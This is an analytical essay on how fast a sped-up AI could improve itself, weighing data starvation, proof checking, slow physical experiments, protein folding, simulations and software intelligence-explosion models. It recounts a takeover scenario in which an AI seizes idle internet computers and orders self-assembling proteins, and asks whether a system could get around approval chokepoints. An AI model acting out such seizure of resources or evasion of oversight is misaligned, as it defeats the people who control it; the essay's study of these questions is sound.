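Stored text is the simplest source of fast information. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a book of 100,000 words takes about seven hours. A mind running a million times faster would finish it in 25 milliseconds. An internet connection that carries a billion bits a second would give that mind a thousand bits per subjective second, about five times what it would need to read plain English at 240 words per subjective minute. A library of a million such books would take it around 800 subjective years to read.

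In real time, however, it would finish the library in seven hours. It could then reread the books and look for connections that no human reader had lived long enough to find, but new text would arrive only as fast as people wrote it. A language model has already done much of this reading in training. Stored text would therefore delay starvation only very briefly in real time, even though the delay would be long in subjective time.

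*Self-play* creates new experience instead of drawing on a limited stock. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017. It started with the rules of Go and no records of human games, then played nearly five million games against itself in three days. A person playing nonstop at one hour per game would need more than 500 years to play as many. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess by self-play, and Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games.

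Self-play avoids starvation by turning Hutter's third case into his first. The opponent and the board are both inside the computer, so the environment speeds up along with the agent. This works only if the rules fully describe the environment and the computer can apply them with little computation. In Go, for example, updating the board after a move takes far less computation than choosing the move.

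A program can also run out of things to learn in a small environment. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which a program can easily learn perfect play by repeatedly playing against itself and then cannot improve, however fast it runs. Go is large enough to avoid this problem in practice. But Silver and Sutton concede that systems trained this way never progressed from closed problems with a precisely defined score to the open-ended problems of the real world. Selling is an open-ended problem, for example, because no complete set of rules describes how customers behave.

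Simulation extends the idea to environments whose rules people know only approximately. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could build a *world model*, which predicts what would follow from its actions, and use it to plan. The system would keep correcting the model as real results came in. Between corrections it could rehearse many times, but it would be learning about the model, including the model's mistakes. An engineer can learn a great deal about airflow from a simulated wing when the equations are sound, but a salesman practicing on a simulated customer may learn only what its programmer already believed about customers.

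All these sources of experience run on computers, and computers would seem very slow to a mind running a million times faster than a human's. A processor that ticks a billion times a second would give it only a thousand ticks per subjective second. A program that takes half a minute to compile into a form the processor can run would keep the mind waiting for about a year. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second would show it a new picture every four and a half hours. An engineer this fast could not work by the usual method of making a change, running the program and seeing what happens.

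The slow computer would still be useful. A person needs perhaps ten seconds to add two long numbers on paper, while even a machine that seemed to tick a thousand times a second could do thousands of such additions in that time. It would also have as much memory as it does now, and could divide suitable work among many processors. The main difficulty is with programs whose steps must run one after another. The hardware that runs the mind may not be able to run other programs just as fast, because the designs that come closest to a millionfold speed-up build one particular network into the circuits. Such a machine can't compile code or simulate a wing.

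At currently available speeds, the problem is much milder. To a system with a speed-up factor of 450, a 4 GHz processor would seem to run at about 9 MHz, roughly the speed of a 1980s personal computer. Programmers were productive on those machines, although they checked their code more carefully before running it.

A fast system can also shorten some waits by doing the work of the people it is waiting for. Suppose it needs a correction to a shared software library whose volunteer maintainers take a week to reply. It could copy the library and make the correction itself, and it would then wait only for the computer to run the tests. The second premise is therefore weakest in software, where a system can replace many slow human answers with faster automated ones. The experiments needed for AI research are harder to speed up this way, because they use scarce computing power as well as time.

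### Mathematics and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics might seem ideal for a starved mind, because a mathematician who knows the definitions and axioms needs no measurements, and a computer can check the finished proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned using a checker of this kind. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more.

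In October 2026, OpenAI gave a much larger demonstration with research mathematics, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that covered 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI put the computing for an average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that average applies to each family, the published results took about 1,100 such hours, not counting failed attempts.

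Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of these claims. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

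The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others because of problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. After the withdrawals, 719 manuscripts remained. The withdrawals show how a single mistake can spread when a system builds new results on its own unchecked ones.

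A complete Lean version removes much of this risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results on long-standing open problems. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files for all ten contained no "sorry", the word an author writes in place of a missing step, so Lean had checked every step of the formal proofs. Mechanical checking can also be fairly quick. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Even if the model had spent all 17 hours waiting, that would have been only about a sixth of the total.

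Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement its author wrote down. People still have to decide whether that is the statement mathematicians care about, and whether it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. People have even more to check when a proof has no formal version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in specialised research problems is hard to establish without expert review.

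If a specialist needed a week for each of the 719 manuscripts, reviewing them all would take one person about 14 years. Mathematicians can share the task, but major results usually take months or years of checking before the field accepts them. The model can start on the next problem without waiting for this. It has to wait only when its next step depends on which of its unformalised results are safe to build on, or on which of them other people find worth pursuing.

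Mathematics is therefore good evidence against the claim that all gains in ability depend on slow information. A system with a proof checker can make progress at the speed of its own hardware, without needing human observation. But this evidence covers only a small part of what people do, because few other subjects have a checker as fast and reliable.

### Boredom and isolation

People who imagine themselves inside a very fast machine often think of solitary confinement. People who had to wait nineteen years for the answer to a simple question would suffer terribly, and some might lose their minds. Whether anything similar could happen to an AI depends on how it works.

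A brain emulation would presumably inherit the human need for company. Its operators could slow it to human speed whenever it wanted a conversation, or run several emulations at the same high speed so that they could answer each other promptly. Fast companions would relieve its isolation more than its lack of new information, because minds that have read the same library and are waiting for the same test result have little new to tell one another.

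A language model gives much less reason to worry about boredom, because it computes only when it has text to read or write. While it waits for a test to finish, it does no computation for that task, and the chip can serve other users. Even if such a model has experiences, it could suffer through the nineteen years only if some process were running during that time.

A designer could build a system that keeps thinking while it waits for an answer. Isolation might then harm its work even if the system felt nothing. A person left alone with a problem eventually gets bored or uneasy and asks somebody, which is often how mistakes come to light. A system without that impulse could keep extending a line of reasoning whose first step was wrong, checking it only against its own output. Running a million times faster than a person, it could build nineteen years of work on a wrong guess in the ten minutes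 before a colleague corrected it.

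## Whether physical experiments set the pace

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, but finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes years, because researchers have to wait to see which patients have one. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly based his case against a sudden takeoff on delays like this.

Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He applies the term to a scenario popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more. It emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and the parcels arrive two days later. When mixed, their contents assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better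 ones. Kelly says "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

His reason is that science needs data nobody has yet. Reading every paper on ageing wouldn't reveal how cells age, because nobody has done the experiments that would settle the question. Those experiments take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Researchers can simulate a cell faster than real time, but they still have to check the simulation against real cells at the cells' own pace.

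Even the scenario Kelly mocks includes a two-day wait for the post. It also assumes, less plausibly, that the first batch of proteins works. If the design needed fifty rounds of correction at two days each, the AI would need more than three months, however fast it thought.

Kelly accepts that AI could greatly accelerate science but rules out instant discovery. He goes too far when he extends this to the whole first year, which is long enough for a great many experiments. His main example, immortality, is also unusually slow to test. Studying a laboratory mouse over its whole lifespan takes two or three years, and a human study would take decades. An AI could become far more capable than people without curing ageing, because it would need only the experiments that bear on its own improvement.

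### Whether laboratories are short of scientists or of time

In 2011 Sandberg asked an online discussion group what would most limit how fast an intelligence could amplify itself. He listed seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, argues that none of them is likely to prevent an explosion.

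The article concedes that some experiments cannot be sped up by adding resources, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But it is hard to know in advance which ones. One researcher studying chip manufacture might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one could get the same information from a much smaller and quicker test.

Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that it would be a strange coincidence if research were limited both by the supply of scientists and by the physical speed of experiments. Laboratories would employ more good scientists if they could find and afford them, so a shortage of scientists already limits research. It would be stranger still for experiments to be running as fast as physics allows, because scientists are the people who invent faster ones. If the world had twice as many scientists, some of them would presumably find ways to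 beat the current speeds. Loosemore and Goertzel add that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, but "they do not complain that nature is just too slow".

The history of DNA sequencing supports them. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, ending in 2003, and a modern machine can read a human genome in about a day, nearly 5,000 times faster. Researchers achieved this by finding better ways to read DNA, whose chemistry hadn't changed, though developing the machines took years of laboratory work.

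The coincidence is less strange than it sounds, however. A sensible manager with a fixed budget hires scientists until the next one would add less than the same money spent on equipment, and so ends up short of both. Drug companies complain about both, since their patents run down while they wait for trial results. The argument does show that experiments could probably run faster than they do now, but not how much faster, which matters a great deal when the claim is about a factor of a thousand.

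Loosemore and Goertzel try to defend a speedup of at most 1,000 times, and say that no analysis could yield sensible conclusions about a millionfold increase. At 1,000 times, they write, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in one day. The estimate is reasonable, because a day would hold 24,000 hours of thinking, or 12 working years, and physicists had already made the measurements that Einstein relied on.

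They also say that such an AI might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in one year, but only if the speed of physical experiments "did not become a significant factor within that range". Kelly objects that it would. By the waiting formula, a thousandfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waits take up no more than a thousandth of the time research takes today. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. To develop it a thousand times faster, a company would have to finish everything, including the trials, in less than four days.

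Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring something that changes early. In the 1990s, trials of HIV drugs began to measure the amount of virus in patients' blood, which falls within weeks, instead of waiting for patients to become ill or die. But doctors trusted this measure because earlier studies had followed patients long enough to show that it predicted illness. An early measure saves time on later trials only after slower studies have validated it.

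In a commentary published with the 2012 book version of Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the futurist Peter Bishop made a different complaint, that they are reluctant to say how fast an explosion has to be. The 2011 article would count even a climb that takes a century. That would be a gradual takeoff, which Kelly could agree was likely without retracting anything in his essay.

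### How much people could learn from the data they have

Perhaps an AI would need fewer experiments because people have made poor use of the results they already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues for this with a story in *That Alien Message* (2008). The stars begin to flicker in a code, sending Earth one bit (a yes-or-no signal) each second. They stop after about six weeks and some four million bits, then send another message every ten years. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, spends the gaps analyzing the messages. Within a few messages, scientists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders live so slowly that three of their days last half a billion human years, and they never suspect how much people have learned about them.

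Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an AI in humanity's place. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as the leading one, by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple.

One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one theory from about a million, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. Human scientists fall far short of that limit. But a bit helps only if it is new and relevant to the question, and most of the bits in a photograph of an apple have no bearing on gravity.

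Yudkowsky's historical evidence comes from Einstein. According to *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein reached general relativity by asking what form the laws of physics ought to take, and used the anomaly in Mercury's orbit only to check his answer. A reader pointed out in the comments that Einstein had spent 1913 to 1915 on the wrong track, and that one of the main reasons he turned back was that his equations gave only half the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The reply was "Correction accepted." Einstein still needed very little data, but without that measurement he might have stayed on the wrong track for longer.

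Forecasting offers more systematic evidence that some people draw better conclusions than others from the same facts. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. The best of them were as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead. They also did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that this gives no reason to think people are close to them. He also reports that experts improve only where they get clear feedback, which is why weather forecasters become good at their work and stockbrokers generally don't.

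The computational physicist who writes as titotal gives the fullest reply to the claim about the apple, arguing that many theories would fit the same three frames. The apple might fall because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground exerts a constant pull on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so an AI that preferred simple theories would have little reason to favour it. It would have even less reason to favour general relativity, which differs from Newton's theory by amounts that no webcam could detect.

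More footage would help very little. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The figure titotal gives is ten times smaller because of an error in converting force to acceleration. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of this attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he had to build an apparatus with lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

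titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, since a hypothesis can be on the list without being probable. But an AI that wants to build something has to know which hypothesis on its list is true. The objection is convincing about data that never recorded the relevant effect. It says much less about large collections of good measurements that people have not fully understood, and protein structures were one of those.

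### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried since the 1960s to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. They could measure a shape in the laboratory, often with X-rays, but a difficult protein could take years.

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 the company had published predictions for some 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as people had measured in half a century. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay about Kohli's research at DeepMind, describes using AI on "root node" bottlenecks in science, which are obstacles whose removal opens up many other lines of work. Protein structure is a good example.

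Kelly's defenders can point out that AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured structures in a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. No amount of intelligence would have made it possible to train the same program on those seven. Testing its accuracy also required laboratory work, because the contest organisers compared its predictions with newly measured structures that the entrants had not seen.

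Yudkowsky's side can claim that the necessary experiments had already been done by 2020. DeepMind didn't need a new laboratory to build AlphaFold 2, and biologists had collected most of the data for other reasons. The field still lacked a method for learning from that data, and a better thinker might have found one years earlier. Kelly's examples of problems that thought alone cannot solve were ageing, cancer, fusion and particle physics, and AlphaFold 2 doesn't show he was wrong about those. But the scenario he mocked included an AI that solves protein folding, and that step now looks much less far-fetched.

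"A few more hours" still looks too short. The final version of AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days to train, after several years of development in which the team tried many designs. A much faster thinker could have shortened the development, but it would have had to wait for computers to train each version. The scenario also required an AI to design artificial proteins that did a particular job. Researchers now use AI for this too, but they still make and test batches of candidates in the laboratory because many fail.

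Protein folding therefore supports only the narrower claim that an AI can make sudden progress where people have spent decades collecting the right measurements but have not worked out how to use them. How often this happens is an open question, but few fields have an archive as large, uniform and accurate as the one for protein structures.

### A simulation in which every test takes the same time

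Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tries to quantify the dispute in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk simulated a researcher who has to choose which hypothesis to test next. The simulation includes 100 real hypotheses. Some can be tested only after others have been confirmed, and whether one brings any benefit depends on which others the researcher has already accepted. Most versions also include duds, which never bring any benefit.

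In this model, intelligence is the probability, β, that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks one at random. An ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. Each test takes the same time for both. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each and measured how long the researchers took to make every possible gain.

| Scenario | Ordinary researcher (time units) | Superintelligent researcher | Speed-up |
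|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital: 10% known, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk points to the first two rows. When good hypotheses are easy to find, superintelligence speeds up the search by a factor of only 1.8. Adding duds raises this factor to 7.5, mainly because the ordinary researcher wastes time on them. The superintelligent researcher's time barely changes, from 12.2 units to 13.1. Slow experiments, by contrast, leave the factor near 9 but make the whole search about a hundred times longer for everybody.

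The approval delays represent what Luuk calls chokepoints. Ten of the hypotheses on which most others depend require permission, which in the digital case makes each of them take 20 times as long to test. This makes the superintelligent researcher 4.9 times slower and the ordinary one 1.6 times slower. The delays add more time for the ordinary researcher, about 56 units compared with 41, but they take up a larger share of the superintelligent researcher's time because it has so little other work to do. The superintelligent researcher still finishes almost three times sooner. The model gives neither researcher a way around an approval, so it doesn't show whether a clever system would find one.

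How much of this is a discovery about intelligence, and how much did Luuk put in at the start? If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses is worth testing, the chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)*r*. The speed-up is the ratio of the two researchers' chances:

speed-up = (0.9 + 0.1*r*) / (0.1 + 0.9*r*)

This gives 1.7 when half the hypotheses are worth testing and 8.3 when one in a hundred is. The result can never exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. As Luuk says, this ceiling doesn't depend on how hard the task is, but it depends entirely on the two values of β. When he gives the weaker researcher a β of 0.009, the ceiling becomes 100 and the simulated speed-up in the physical case rises to 55. Nobody has measured β for a scientist or an AI, so neither 9 nor 100 is a forecast.

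The assumption that a test has a fixed length matters even more. Luuk calls it his model's strongest structural commitment. It excludes the possibility that Loosemore and Goertzel rely on, that better scientists invent faster experiments. Luuk replies that a new method needs its own slow validation, as the HIV measure did, but he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

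Luuk also assumes that each test settles only one hypothesis, but a well-designed experiment can settle many. If one blood sample among 1,024 is contaminated, finding it by testing samples one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A laboratory can find it in ten by testing a mixture of half the samples, then repeating this with whichever half contains the contaminated one. Luuk says that richer experiments would bring only a constant-factor improvement, but in this example the factor is about 50.

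Finally, his simulated researchers spend no time thinking. A team that deliberates for a month before each experiment would get the same score as one that decides in a second, so the model can't measure the benefit of faster thinking. The simulation is best read as a statement of Kelly's position that if experiments can't be shortened and each one answers a single question, intelligence can only reduce the number of wasted experiments.

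### Returns to intelligence in biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between these extremes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much additional intelligence helps when other things are also scarce, and listed five factors that could limit it: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to help overcome some of these over time, for example through the invention of better experiments, but thought others would always remain.

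For biology, his guess was that AI could make progress at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of advances into 5 to 10. He stopped far short of a thousandfold, even though his company sells AI and so has reason to be optimistic. The waiting formula gives a tenfold limit if about a tenth of the time that research now takes could not be shortened. Progress at that rate would transform medicine, but it would still take years.

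## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs, so researchers don't have to wait for patients as drug researchers do. They can change how a model learns, train a small version and check its score, sometimes within a day. A better training method also produces a better AI, which can then search for further improvements. AI research is therefore the strongest case for a hard takeoff.

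### The speed explosion

The earliest version of the argument was about faster computers. Solomonoff's 1985 paper described an "infinity point", a date by which machines doing their own research would, on paper, have made unlimited progress. Yudkowsky gave the simplest version in 1996, when he was 17. Computing speed was then doubling about every two years, with people doing the research. Suppose machines of human ability took over, and each doubling still needed two years of work. The first would take two years. The machines would then think twice as fast, so they would finish the next in one year and the one after that in six months:

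2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The total never passes four years, however many terms we add. Twenty doublings would make the machines about a million times faster, and the twentieth would take two minutes. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished this *speed explosion* from an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. An intelligence explosion also requires that a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionately more intelligent design.

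The sum works only if every step speeds up. Suppose design gets faster as before, but each new chip takes three months to make, roughly the time an advanced chip spends in the factory today. Twenty doublings would then take nine years, with four spent on design and five on manufacturing. The tenth design would take a day and a half, but making the chips would still take three months. From then on, speed would double about every three months. That is exponential growth with no infinity point, although a 16-fold increase every year would still be far faster than anything in the history of computing.

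The sum also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which has not been true of chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he points out that single processors had become little faster since 2004. He expects an AI to gain more from better algorithms, or from spreading onto existing computers, than from waiting for new chips.

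### Returns on speed

In "Returns on Speed", a section of the same work, Yudkowsky argues that faster thinking would be valuable because discoveries build on one another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane and the internal combustion engine at the same time, for example. A fast mind can work through a long chain of such steps in a short time. He considers two objections.

The first advanced AI might need most of the available hardware just to think slowly. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doubts that it would give people much more time. An AI that is slow because its algorithms are poor has more to gain from improving them, so a slow start could lead to faster growth later.

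Yudkowsky also answers the objection that fast thought is useless without fast instruments. He argues that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, so they must be shorter of thinking time than of equipment, whereas astronomers schedule every minute on their telescopes. The test is useful, but it can miss some delays, since a biologist who goes home while cells grow is still waiting for the cells. AI companies run their chips day and night, so by Yudkowsky's own test AI research looks more like astronomy, where equipment is the limit, than like an ordinary laboratory.

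He accepts that a fast AI might still spend much of its time waiting. He jokes that an AI that took over the world in four days might complain of having waited 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins.

Even so, delaying a small part of a process can greatly slow its growth, as Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows. When Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Its intensity therefore doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, about a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky suggests that the need to build new instruments could slow an intelligence explosion in a similar way,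 though he doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes less time if recalcitrance falls and more if it rises.

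Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case for self-improvement in which each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would. He argues against this case by pointing out that human ancestors did not need longer and longer periods of evolution for each large gain in intelligence. But natural selection is very different from engineering, so improvements may be harder or easier for an AI to make than they were through evolution.

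The ratio of effort to difficulty is a clear way to state the disagreement but can't settle it. Neither quantity has a unit, so any observed rate of progress fits many combinations of the two. More recent work replaces them with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

### The software intelligence explosion

AI can improve without new chips if researchers find better software, which includes training methods, model designs, data and the programs that let a model use tools. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all of this research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If progress then kept accelerating, this would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

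In Forethought's simplest model, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling takes more papers. If the second takes six and the third takes 18, two AIs need three months for the second and four AIs need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing. But if the second takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the first three doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continued without limit, all the doublings together would take eight months.

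Progress holds steady if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many AIs are there to write them. Forethought expresses this with *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles once. To double software again, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor, while the workforce doubles, so

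length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

When r is above 1, the work grows more slowly than the workforce, so progress accelerates. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 100 days | 10 months | 91 years |
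| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 5 days | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even when r is 0.7 and progress is slowing down, software improves 32-fold in ten months. Nobody knows how much improvement it would take to get an AI from human level to far beyond it. If 32-fold were enough, takeoff would be fast whether or not r was above 1. If it took a millionfold improvement, takeoff would last months or a lifetime, depending on r. The last column assumes that r never changes, although r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the chips.

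Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Its figures come mostly from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. These figures measure efficiency and leave out some gains, such as new abilities, so Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in a software explosion would not get more chips every year as past researchers did.

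The final range includes both a slowdown and a rapid explosion. The adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and each is about a factor of two, which is enough to turn one outcome into the other. Forethought concludes that an explosion is at least decently likely if AI automates all of this research and people don't intervene. That conclusion is reasonable given the historical figures, but they don't justify much confidence in it.

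Training the largest models takes months, which causes a delay like the one in the chip factory. If every generation needed a two-month training run, software could not keep improving at ever shorter intervals. Forethought answers that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a model with the equivalent of ten times as much computing. The shorter run would use about a third of the gain, measured in doublings. The explosion would come later and build more slowly, but it could still happen.

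In practice, the stock of chips would not stay fixed either. Forethought distinguishes elsewhere between three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs, or chip production. Each round of the software loop is delayed by a training run, which takes weeks or months. A new chip design must be tested and manufactured, which usually takes more than a year. Expanding production requires building factories and the specialised machines inside them, which takes several years. The software loop could therefore repeat many times before the first additional factory opened. If software progress stalled first, more and better chips might restart it, but the takeoff would then take years.

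### Queueing for chips

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments a week, and its staff propose ten. If AIs propose 500, the company can still run only ten, so the formula for waiting applies to the whole research programme. The company gains only by choosing the ten best proposals.

AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

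Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating a house. *Complements* have to grow together, like buses and drivers. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

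In a simple case, chips and researchers contribute equally at the start and only the number of researchers grows. If σ is 2, a hundred times as many researchers produce 30 times as much research, and adding more researchers keeps increasing that with no upper limit. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only 1.98 times as much, and no number of them can produce more than twice as much.

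Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if research computing and researchers are complements, a software explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one much easier to find. In that case, human researchers would set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers look like substitutes. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58.

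They then considered that researchers might need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10 from the same companies and years. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

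The two results point to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training its models, every year. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, that 90 per cent of its computing for research and development went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed the same every year. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

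Which assumption is better depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But a fixed ability to predict this way multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, while the number of AI researchers keeps growing. To avoid waiting for computing power, those researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

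Forethought suggests other ways to get more from the same chips. AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on improvements that don't require large training runs. More efficient training would reduce the compute each experiment needs. These are good reasons to expect faster progress than the second estimate implies, but nobody has shown that such savings can continue through twenty doublings.

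### More workers and abler workers

In Forethought's r, an AI that can do new kinds of work counts as more copies of an old one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that greater numbers can't always make up for less ability. If they could, as is usually assumed, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

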